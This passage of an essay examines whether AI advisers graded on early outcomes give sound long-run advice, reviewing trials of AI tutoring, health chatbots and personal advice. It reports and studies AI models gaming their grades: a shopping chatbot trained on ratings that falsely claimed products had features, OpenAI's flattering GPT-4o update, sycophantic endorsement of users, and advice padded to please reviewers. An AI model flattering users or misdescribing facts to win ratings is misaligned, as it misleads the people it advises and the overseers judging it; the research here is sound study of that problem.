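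This is good evidence that AI models can forecast experiments they have not read about, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast long-run effects. Vivalt included results measured at different times, but the main analysis doesn't separate short follow-ups from long ones. The papers range from survey experiments to a two-year trial of an AI tutor in schools, and none appears to follow children into adulthood. An error of 0.053 SD would also matter more for adult outcomes, because the average effect of childhood programmes on them is smaller than that.

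Other recent work leaves the same gap. Vivalt describes a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, which found that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. Most were survey experiments in psychology and political science. Raj Chetty and colleagues (2026) used "digital twins" to predict how people in job training would have fared without it. This could help researchers who have no comparison group, but forecasting a programme's effect before the results exist is a different task.

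Researchers can't fill the gap by asking a model to predict the adult results of Perry Preschool or Moving to Opportunity, because those results are almost certainly in its training data. Some forecasting studies have told a model to ignore information from after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared this with testing models on events absent from their training data, and found the instruction a poor substitute.

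A fair test needs long-run results that come out after a model's training ends. Few long trials report each year, so collecting enough results would take time. Researchers could start by recording forecasts for studies still under way, such as the high-school results of Tennessee's preschool children or the adult earnings of Boston's. They could give a model the early results and compare its forecasts with those from a surrogate index and a simple rule, such as assuming that the adult effect will equal the effect remaining after two years.

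## What happens when the effects of AI help are measured again later?

Follow-ups with people who got help from an AI model have mostly found that the effects had shrunk or disappeared, though students in one experiment still had some of their gains a week later. The longest follow-up in the main trials was at a hospital in China, three to six months after the help ended, and the others came within weeks. The trials tested personal advice, medical advice and tutoring, but not advice to a government.

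### Personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for the UK government's AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 people. Each person talked for 20 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group talked about hobbies.

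About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, because the model gave some advice in those conversations too.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood and health into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% range: 0.03 to 0.15 lower). Two to three weeks later the gap was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

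It is unclear whether the advice made people feel worse or the hobby conversations made people feel better. The paper's summary says the advice temporarily reduced wellbeing, while its discussion says the hobby conversations temporarily raised it. Either way, an evaluator who stopped after 20 minutes would have rated the advice lower because of a difference that soon disappeared.

People who said they had followed the advice had higher wellbeing at follow-up than those who had not, by 0.11, but the same difference in the hobby group was 0.17. People who were ready to make changes in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. A developer who surveyed only its own users would not have the hobby group for comparison, and might take the 0.11 difference as evidence that the advice worked.

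Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and wellbeing at follow-up was slightly higher (by 0.05) than with impersonal advice. But the people who got personalised advice ended up no better off than the hobby group.

People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, so bad advice could do serious harm. This trial can't show how much, because a filter replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one such message.

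Two to three weeks is also a short time to judge advice about a career or a relationship. Someone who leaves a job to retrain may be worse off for months but better off afterwards, as many people in job-training programmes were. The trial found no detectable benefit to wellbeing from the advice over a chat about hobbies within three weeks, but it doesn't show what happened later.

### Advice before a hospital visit

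*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. The month-long experiment began in June 2025 at a large public hospital in China and covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits. For a randomly chosen group of doctors, half the patients got a link to a chatbot before their appointment. The link stopped working after the visit.

The chatbot attached warnings to about nine in ten mentions of antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without a warning 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects developers' worries about legal liability, since recommending the wrong drug is riskier for a company than recommending an unnecessary test.

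Patients' treatment moved in the same direction. The table shows the effect of being offered the chatbot, in percentage points.

| Share of visits with | At the original visit | Three to six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | No detectable difference |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +1.6 |

Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. If the offer affected only the patients who used the chatbot, using it cut prescriptions by about 27 points and raised testing by about 16.

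The effect on prescriptions faded completely, but more than half of the effect on testing seems to have lasted, though this later result is only marginally significant and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. Perhaps some patients had learned to ask for tests, or went on to consult other AI tools. The doctors' habits did not change. After the experiment ended, those who had seen patients with the chatbot prescribed and tested at the same rates as other doctors.

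None of this shows whether the patients became healthier. Doctors in China have long overprescribed antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions could be an improvement, but some patients may have missed drugs they needed. Patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, another marginal result. They may have recovered sooner, or just felt less need to come back.

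Patients' opinions are no better a guide. Among chatbot users who answered a survey, 84% rated the chatbot very helpful, but patients who had been offered it were less likely than other patients to say they would fully follow their doctor's advice (84.5% compared with 90%). This could be good or bad, depending on whether the doctor was right.

### Schoolwork without the AI

Studies of AI in education first need to separate what a student has learned from what the AI model has done. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, define learning as a lasting change in what someone can do unaided. They cite a meta-analysis of 69 studies in which AI tools raised "academic performance" by about 0.7 SD, a large effect, and argue that this probably reflects immediate success at the task more than learning.

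Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* how much students' results when practising with AI can differ from their results on a later test without it. Nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session they practised on a set of problems, then took a test without AI. Some practised with an ordinary chat assistant based on GPT-4, others with a tutor version that gave hints and held back answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. The table compares the results of the two AI groups with those of the students who had no AI, as reported in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

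| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | About the same |

The practice score included answers that came from the assistant, while the test measured only what students could do alone, so the lack of a gain on the test isn't fade-out. The test also came in the same session, which left little time for fading. Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary assistant as a "crutch" and so got less out of the practice. A test so soon afterwards can't show whether the students who fell behind later caught up.

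### A second test a week later

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) report an experiment from spring 2025 in which 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use AI and told the others not to. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, the researchers gave everyone another test and another essay to write, unannounced and again without AI.

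Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second, so 54% of the gain remained after a week. Measured in standard deviations, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.21, so 75% remained. The two percentages differ because scores were less spread out on the second test, which had ten questions instead of five.

It is also possible that the lead didn't fade. The difference between the two results could easily be chance (p = 0.32), and cheating probably inflated the first one. Students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, but nobody did on the second. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for 17% to 22% of the first lead. Without it, that lead would have been about 6 points, and about two-thirds of it would have lasted. But the second result is not statistically significant by the usual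 standard (p = 0.068), so the evidence that any gain lasted is not strong either.

Contractor and Reyes also read the chat records to see how students had used AI. Of those who used it, 61% treated it as a tutor (mostly asking for explanations), 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. The table shows the difference, in SD, between each group and the students who were not allowed AI. AI was available only for the first essay.

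| Use of AI | First test | Test a week later | First essay | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| To do the work | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best essays in the first session. A week later, their advantage was gone. A teacher who graded only the first essay would have ranked them well above the students who used AI as a tutor.

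The last row probably describes only six or seven students, though. The fall in their essay ratings is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but their low score on the second test is not (p = 0.54). The students also chose how to use AI, so those who had it write the essay may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

Randomised experiments give better evidence that the type of use matters. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some users of an AI tool towards using it as a tutor, for example by having it hold back answers or by telling students to take notes. In four of the six, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. One of the four is the trial in Turkey, where students with the tutor version scored 0.18 SD higher than those with the ordinary assistant. In the other two, steering made no clear difference to learning.

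Students' estimates of how much AI helps can be very inaccurate. Those who had not been allowed AI thought it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect, but those who had been allowed it guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the measured effect.

### Seven weeks of practice

Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, waited seven weeks before the final test. The study covered 89 students on a university statistics course. All of them first attempted questions with an AI agent that withheld the solutions, then studied the normal course material. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of practice with the agent, spread over the seven weeks:

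- Some students answered questions that the agent adapted to their earlier answers. They averaged 78 out of 100 on the final test.
- Some answered a fixed list of questions and got no feedback. They averaged 75.
- The rest asked the agent whatever they liked. They averaged 67.

Only the difference between the first group and the last is statistically significant. That difference fits the results from Turkey and Middlebury, since students seem to learn more when they have to produce answers themselves.

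Despite its title, the study can't show whether the gains from the first AI session lasted. Every student had that session and kept practising with AI afterwards, so there was nobody to compare them with.

The comparison between the three kinds of practice has weaknesses too. Akgun and Toker excluded students who had not followed the procedures or whose data were incomplete, which left 27, 28 and 34 students in the three groups. If the two groups with more demanding practice lost more of their less committed students, their average scores would be too high. Students' scores on an earlier version of the test also barely predicted their later results, which is strange and suggests that the test may have been a noisy measure of what they knew.

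### AI tutors in schools

The larger school trials lasted longer than these experiments, but their results come from tests taken during the tutoring or as soon as it ended. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Teachers in 24 of 48 maths classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini model in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students in those classes then scored 0.26 SD higher than the others, with a 95% range of 0.03 to 0.49. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

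The tutoring ended on 5 December 2025, and the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' trials, lists 10 December as the end of data collection. The 0.26 SD is therefore a posttest effect. If it faded as much as the average effect in the meta-analysis of 87 trials, about 0.18 SD would be left six to twelve months later. This is a rough guess, because nobody knows whether gains from AI tutoring fade at the same rate.

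Google and Fab AI equate the 0.258 SD gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, which makes it sound more permanent than the evidence supports. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, an overview of earlier trials, traces similar claims to an estimate that a year of school in poorer countries raises literacy by 0.15 to 0.21 SD. Dividing 0.258 by those figures gives the 1.2 to 1.7 years. The number is large partly because students in these countries usually progress slowly, and it doesn't mean that the Gemini classes will still be a year ahead next year.

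The same overview describes an earlier trial in Ghana of a maths tutor that students used through WhatsApp. After eight months, their scores on a 35-question test had risen by 5.1 points, against 2.1 points in the comparison group. These results also come from the end of the programme, by which time a quarter of the students had dropped out.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest trial, which ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The students were behind in maths and already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they practised on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Their maths scores rose by about 0.06 SD a year more than those of other students, and by about 0.08 SD more in the second year. The district tested students each term while the programme was running, so the results don't show how much of the gain remains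 after it stops.

A follow-up in Tennessee might not reveal much about AI tutoring, because the students barely used the tutor. The typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. The gains were also close to what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

Oreopoulos and Low also report a small companion experiment in the same district that did include a delayed test. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and imprecisely estimated. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found the most encouraging delayed results when AI help was part of practice that required three correct answers in a row. Those gains were only marginally significant and were concentrated on material the students had practised.

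Some trials could not measure lasting effects even if researchers retested the students later. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the British maths platform Eedi randomly chose between human tutoring and AI-drafted, human-checked tutoring for each session, so the same student could get both. If that student did well a year later, nobody could tell which kind of tutoring had helped. The researchers suggest giving each student one kind throughout and following them for several months.

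*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school. But students may later remember more from one kind of tutor than from the other.

Student ratings are a poor substitute for later tests. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on 7,200 students over three semesters, with instructors designing their own AI tools. The students learned more, but their course evaluations did not change.

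### Advice on public policy

Chen and colleagues mention a 2025 study that comes closer to public policy. Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Giacomo Opocher gave randomly chosen voters access to a chatbot that answered questions about ballot initiatives. An experiment like this can show whether a chatbot changes what people know or how they vote. To find out whether the voters chose well, researchers would also have to measure what the policies did, possibly many years later.

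A trial of AI advice to officials would be harder still. Suppose researchers randomly chose half of a large group of towns to get AI advice on preschools, and the advice led a quarter of those towns to adopt a better programme. Suppose also that the better programme improved children's adult outcomes by 0.04 SD, the average across the 29 American programmes with adult follow-ups. The effect of the advice, averaged over all the towns that got it, would be:

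0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 SD

Researchers would need to follow more than 150,000 children into adulthood for an effect of that size to reach statistical significance, even if the towns were otherwise identical. The AI model would also be long out of date by then. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model with a newer version before the eight weeks of lessons ended.

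## What does grading on early results teach an AI adviser, and would reviewers notice?

Grading on early results can teach an AI adviser to recommend whatever looks good early and to tell people what they want to hear. Reviewers have a fair chance of noticing flattery or false claims, because these show up in the answers. They are much less likely to notice advice that goes wrong years later, because it looks good at the time of the review.

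Nobody seems to have trained a model on the posttest results of social programmes and then followed the people affected by its advice. The evidence comes from experiments on shopping and personal advice, a faulty update to ChatGPT, and calculations based on trials of childhood programmes.

### The case for relying on reviewers

A sceptic can accept that grades are imperfect but doubt that they would do lasting damage, because if training produced perverse advice, people would see the bad results and the developer would change how advice is graded.

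Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, argued along these lines in a 2019 exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The debate was about whether powerful AI systems would be dangerous, but his argument also applies to advice. LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard and expected mistakes, just as some early jetliners lost their wings. He thought the important thing was to have a way to change an objective quickly when problems surfaced. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently dropped time spent in the app as a criterion.

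The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought the example supported his own side, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people and had replaced it only afterwards. LeCun and Russell both describe the case accurately, but they disagree about how much damage a wrong objective can do before someone corrects it. The amount of damage depends on how soon it shows.

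### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that tested the review argument in practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

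OpenAI's reviews did not stop the launch. The model did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that expert testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some of them still felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

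The reviews after launch caught the problem quickly. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The second half of this story supports the sceptic, since a fault in one of the world's most widely used models lasted less than a week. But anyone could see the flattery by reading the model's replies, without waiting to learn how the users' lives turned out.

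### Results that arrive after the review

Advice about preschools may have no such visible fault. Suppose that in 2010, when the first children in the trial finished Tennessee's preschool programme, a model had advised officials to copy it. The early results would have supported the advice, and the sixth-grade results did not come out until 2022. By then about eleven more year groups had started the programme.

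Reviewers can catch only what appears before their own evaluation ends, so if they have the same early results as the grader, they repeat the grade.

Reviewers' corrections can even make a model's advice worse. If reviewers had judged Boston's preschools by test scores, they might have trained the model to stop recommending them before the rise in college entry appeared.

Paul Christiano (2019), who helped to develop RLHF, expects in the discussion of *What failure looks like* that developers could train more capable AI to produce results that look acceptable to the people watching. The results would look fine even when things had gone badly wrong, because the problem would involve facts too complicated for people to understand. Carl Shulman replies that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and to undo errors such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks.

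The objection about social programmes doesn't depend on who is right. Any reviewer could understand a child's test scores at age twelve, but those scores don't exist yet when the child is five.

### Three ways an early grade can fail

An early grade can be uninformative, it can be biased towards quick gains, or the adviser can learn to influence it. The table shows what happens in each case if the developer chooses from more candidates or trains for longer.

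| Failure | Example | Result of selecting harder |
|---|---|---|
| The grade carries little information | Test scores that barely predict adult outcomes | The advice improves slightly |
| The grade favours quick, visible gains | Employment after six months, which undervalues job training | The advice gets worse |
| The adviser shapes its advice to win the grade | A chatbot that exaggerates what a product can do | The grade becomes a poorer guide to the advice |

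Choosing a programme by an uninformative grade is little better than picking one at random. A grade that favours quick gains can lead to even worse choices than that, because it gives low scores to some of the best programmes.

In both of those cases the adviser may be honest. A reviewer who looks for false statements will find none, because the recommendation accurately reflects a poor measure. Advice shaped to win the grade is easier to catch if it contains claims that someone can check. An adviser can give such advice without intending to deceive, because training makes whatever earned high ratings more common, and sometimes that is exaggeration.

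### Picking the best of ten programmes

Suppose an adviser compares ten programmes whose posttest effects follow a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.20 SD, and recommends the one with the largest effect. On average, the largest of ten such values lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

expected lead on the grade = 1.54 × 0.20 = 0.31 SD

To forecast the gain in adulthood, multiply this lead by the slope that links posttest effects to adult effects. Across Hart and colleagues' 29 programmes the slope was 0.13, or 0.04 without Perry Preschool:

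- at a slope of 0.13, the adult gain is 0.31 × 0.13 = 0.04 SD
- at a slope of 0.04, the adult gain is 0.31 × 0.04 = 0.01 SD

A developer who saw only the grade would therefore think the adviser was at least seven times as useful as it was. The larger adult gain is still worth having, because the average childhood programme improves adult outcomes by about 0.04 SD and choosing by posttest would roughly double that benefit. At the lower slope, choosing by posttest would add less than a third to the benefit, and the slope could even be zero.

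Choosing from more programmes raises the grade much more than the adult benefit. With a hundred programmes, the expected lead on the grade is 0.50 SD, but the adult gain is only 0.07 SD at the higher slope and 0.02 SD at the lower one.

The same arithmetic shows how a biased grade differs from an uninformative one. If the grade favoured quick gains so strongly that the slope was −0.05, the best-graded of ten programmes would be about 0.02 SD worse than average in adulthood, and the best-graded of a hundred about 0.03 SD worse.

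### Why the slope may not hold

The slope of 0.13 describes how programmes in past trials differed from one another, so a provider who raised a programme's posttest effect by 0.10 SD would not necessarily raise its adult effect by 0.013 SD. Programmes with large posttest effects may also have had better staff or given parents more help, which could have improved children's adult lives independently of test scores. A provider who got the same scores by drilling children on the test would produce none of those benefits.

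The slope may also shrink once officials start choosing programmes by their scores. As an invented example, suppose a programme's posttest effect is the sum of two unrelated parts:

- Lasting learning varies between programmes with a spread of 0.16 SD, and a fifth of it carries over into adulthood.
- Test practice varies with a spread of 0.12 SD, and none of it carries over.

Together they give a spread of √(0.16² + 0.12²) = 0.20 SD, as in the ten-programme example. The slope is the fifth that carries over, multiplied by learning's share of the variance:

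slope = 0.20 × 0.16² ÷ 0.20² = 0.13

Now suppose some providers notice what the adviser recommends and give children much more test practice, so that its spread triples to 0.36 SD.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of posttest effects (SD) | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Slope | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Best of ten: lead on the grade (SD) | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Best of ten: gain in adulthood (SD) | 0.04 | 0.02 |

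The adviser's grade has doubled, but its advice is now half as valuable. An evaluator who still used the old slope would forecast an adult gain of 0.08 SD, four times the true figure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it.

An adviser could weaken the link even if providers changed nothing. A model trained to find large posttest effects might learn to favour programmes that researchers evaluated with tests they had made themselves, which tend to give larger effects.

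### A shopping adviser that learned to please

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot adviser whose customers became more satisfied as its advice got worse. The chatbot worked in a simulated shop, where it helped a customer choose between three products, such as televisions. It could see every product's price and features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger AI model played the customer, chose a product or bought nothing, and rated the service.

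The researchers also scored what the customer actually got, which they call true utility:

- A customer who bought nothing scored 0.
- A customer whose purchase lacked the feature they needed scored −1.
- Any other customer scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

Someone who paid $1,500 for a suitable television when another suitable one cost $1,000 would score 0.67.

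When the simulated customers gave their ratings straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training and true utility fell. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did.

Liang and colleagues then tried hindsight feedback, in which the evaluator rates the advice after seeing its actual or simulated consequences. Before rating the chatbot, the simulated customer learned whether the product met the requirement. The table gives the results for one of the chatbots, Llama-2-7B.

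| When the customer gave the rating | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A customer who left without buying anything would have scored 0, so the chatbot trained on immediate ratings was much worse than no adviser. Hindsight feedback made its advice modestly useful.

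An evaluator who rates advice immediately has to guess how things will turn out, so the chatbot can raise the rating by making the evaluator more hopeful. With hindsight feedback, a separate simulation produces the outcome without using anything the chatbot said, so exaggeration does not raise the rating.

Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of another chatbot, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. The participants rated the chatbot, learned whether any product they had bought met their requirement, and then rated the chatbot again.

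| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the two chatbots.

Training on immediate ratings in the shop also made Llama-3-8B slightly worse outside shopping. Its accuracy on a general test of recognising false answers to questions fell from 57% to 50%. After hindsight training, it was 58%.

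These results show that training on satisfaction can produce false advice, but not how often it does so in the models people use now. Both chatbots were small and are several generations old. AI models supplied the ratings used in training, and the human participants received pre-written answers about imaginary purchases. The researchers found a similar pattern in simulated advice on restaurants and online courses, but there too it was possible to look up whether a choice met the customer's needs, which is not possible for a new preschool programme's effect on its pupils' future earnings.

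The method's mathematical guarantee also depends on how far ahead the evaluator sees. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings come close to ideal ones if that period is long enough, because later results count for less. Suppose a programme could bring equally large benefits every year, and each year counts for 5% less than the one before. After n years of results, 0.95ⁿ of its possible value is still to come, which is 90% after two years and 36% after twenty.

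### People prefer flattering advice

Users of leading models also seem to reward answers that please them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writers of those posts to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

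The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. For about half of them, the model endorsed whatever they had done. Compared with the rest, these people came away more convinced that they were in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. Yet they rated the answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. Two further experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a conflict, gave similar results.

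A developer who graded answers by ratings or return visits would therefore push a model towards flattery. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already. Their experiments show which answers such grading would reward, but OpenAI's account of its 2025 update is better evidence that training on user ratings can make a model more flattering in practice.

People are poor at spotting flattery aimed at themselves. Participants judged the flattering and non-flattering models equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. The models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to endorse them in neutral, academic language. Cheng and colleagues also told some people that an answer came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less but were just as influenced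 by it.

The harm in these experiments is also an early result. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions straight after the conversation and did not find out whether they later apologised. The effect may fade, as the small difference in wellbeing in the UK advice trial did within three weeks. The researchers also heard only one side of each real conflict, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground.

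### How serious is the problem?

Human advisers are also judged on early results. A consultant or minister has usually moved on long before preschool children grow up, and humans celebrated Tennessee's early results. If an AI adviser replaces someone who would also have chosen programmes by their posttest scores, the advice is no worse.

The AI adviser might even do better, because it can draw on the whole literature on fade-out, which most officials have never read any of. It could warn an official that a posttest gain will probably shrink, or that six months is too soon to judge job training. GPT-6 Astra already forecasts the results of new experiments better than a simple average.

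But a model that has the information may not use it. Liang and colleagues' chatbot had the full list of product features and still learned to misdescribe them. The literature will help only if accurate forecasts earn better grades. If officials give higher ratings to a promise of 0.30 SD than to a cautious forecast of 0.10 SD, training on those ratings will favour the promise.

Most errors of this kind would also waste money rather than cause a catastrophe. The trials support this reply, since effects usually shrink towards zero and seldom turn into harm. A government can also close a programme that disappoints. In the ten-programme example, even a poor grade led to a slightly better choice than picking at random.

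AI advice warrants more concern mainly because many people might follow the same adviser. Suppose 100 cities each choose a programme, and the programmes' adult effects vary with a spread of 0.05 SD. If the cities choose independently, good and bad luck mostly cancel, and the spread of their average effect is only 0.05 ÷ √100 = 0.005 SD. If they all follow one model to the same programme, the spread is the full 0.05 SD. The expected result is the same either way, but the shared choice makes a bad result everywhere far more likely.

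Shared choices would also make mistakes harder to detect. Researchers could study Quebec's childcare programme only because the rest of Canada had not adopted it. If every province had followed the same advice in the same year, researchers would have had no comparison group.

Some choices can't be reversed. A government can close a preschool programme, but it can't repeat those years for the children who attended. Chicago could not easily have rebuilt its demolished housing blocks if the displaced children had done badly.

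This answer has weak points. Human advisers also share errors because they read the same studies and follow the same fashions. A model might recommend different programmes to cities with different needs. Officials have limited budgets and answer to colleagues and voters, so they may follow AI advice less readily than people in the UK trial followed advice about their own lives. And when everyone uses the same model, one correction reaches them all, as OpenAI's did. The trials of social programmes give reason to worry about widespread waste and some lasting harm, but little reason to worry about anything worse.

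### Waiting before grading

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to offer at least one opt-in version of their models trained for users' long-term wellbeing. They accept that immediate ratings work well for tasks such as coding and summarising. For personal advice, they suggest several better training signals at different costs. The most expensive is to wait, find out how people fared, and train the model towards conversations that ended in less regret or more clarity.

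*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to collect delayed ratings. A browser extension prompted people to rate a conversation with an AI model, then prompted them again when it detected a related event. Someone who had discussed holiday plans might get the second prompt when a booking confirmation arrived by email. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 conversations and gave second ratings for 71 of them. Trust ratings changed (p = 0.045), mostly downwards. Participants attributed the changes to checking other sources or looking at the options again, rather than to time alone.

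The study had only eight users, so it can't show how often people change their minds. It does show that a developer could collect such ratings, though they would still lack a comparison group. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that follow-ups can be incomplete, biased and intrusive, and propose collecting as little data as possible from people who agree to take part.

Waiting one or two years to grade advice on social programmes would account for much of the fade-out and treat job training more fairly, but it would still miss benefits like Boston's. The developer would probably have replaced the model by then, but could use the results to train its successor.

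### Grading on predicted outcomes

A developer who can't wait for long-run results could reward the adviser for the long-run outcome that early results predict. Anderson and colleagues suggest something similar for conversations, with a model that predicts from the first part of an exchange how it will turn out. For social programmes, the reward could be a surrogate index.

The index improves on a raw posttest score because it can allow for fading, as it did in the GAIN trial. But its assumptions would have to hold for the programmes the adviser chooses, not just those in the original data. An adviser trained to maximise the index would tend to find programmes that raise the early measures without raising the outcome, like the extra test practice in the invented example. Developers could keep some early measures out of the reward and check whether those improve too.

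An index can also steer the adviser away from good programmes, because the adviser would get too little reward for recommending a programme whose benefits don't show up in the early measures.

Simulated hindsight could help in a different way. Before rating advice about a preschool, an evaluator might see several possible futures, some in which the gain fades within a year and others in which a benefit appears at college age. This would make it harder for the adviser to win a high rating by raising hopes. Liang and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate simulation removes the reward for misleading people, because its errors don't depend on what the adviser tells them. But the recommendation could still be wrong, since a simulation based on Perry would teach the adviser to favour intensive preschool, while one based on Tennessee would teach it to be wary.

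### Grading the reasoning and the forecasts

Experts can review an adviser's reasoning straight away. They could check whether it separates posttest effects from later ones and covers what happened to the comparison group and how few studies have long follow-ups. In 2025, OpenAI's testers were a better guide than its users, and the company has since committed to blocking launches over testers' concerns even when user tests look good.

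Expert review has limits too. In Bernard and Schoenegger's study, experts did not consistently beat simple rules at predicting long-run effects, so their approval is weak evidence that a recommendation will work. An adviser could also learn to write reasoning that experts like. For example, it could add a paragraph about fade-out to every answer, which would satisfy a checklist without changing its recommendations.

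Developers could make it harder for the adviser to score well with words alone by requiring it to forecast the effect at fixed dates and penalising it by the square of its error. Suppose one model forecasts that a reading programme's remaining effect after a year will be 0.30 SD, another forecasts 0.15 SD, and the result is 0.12 SD. The penalties are 0.18² = 0.0324 and 0.03² = 0.0009, so the more optimistic model's penalty is 36 times as large.

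Developers could apply this to any trial that reports after the model's training ends, whether or not anyone took the model's advice. They would get far more results than by following up the advice itself, and pleasing the official who asked would not improve the adviser's grade. But most of those results would come from the first year or two of follow-up, and forecasts about adulthood would go ungraded for decades.
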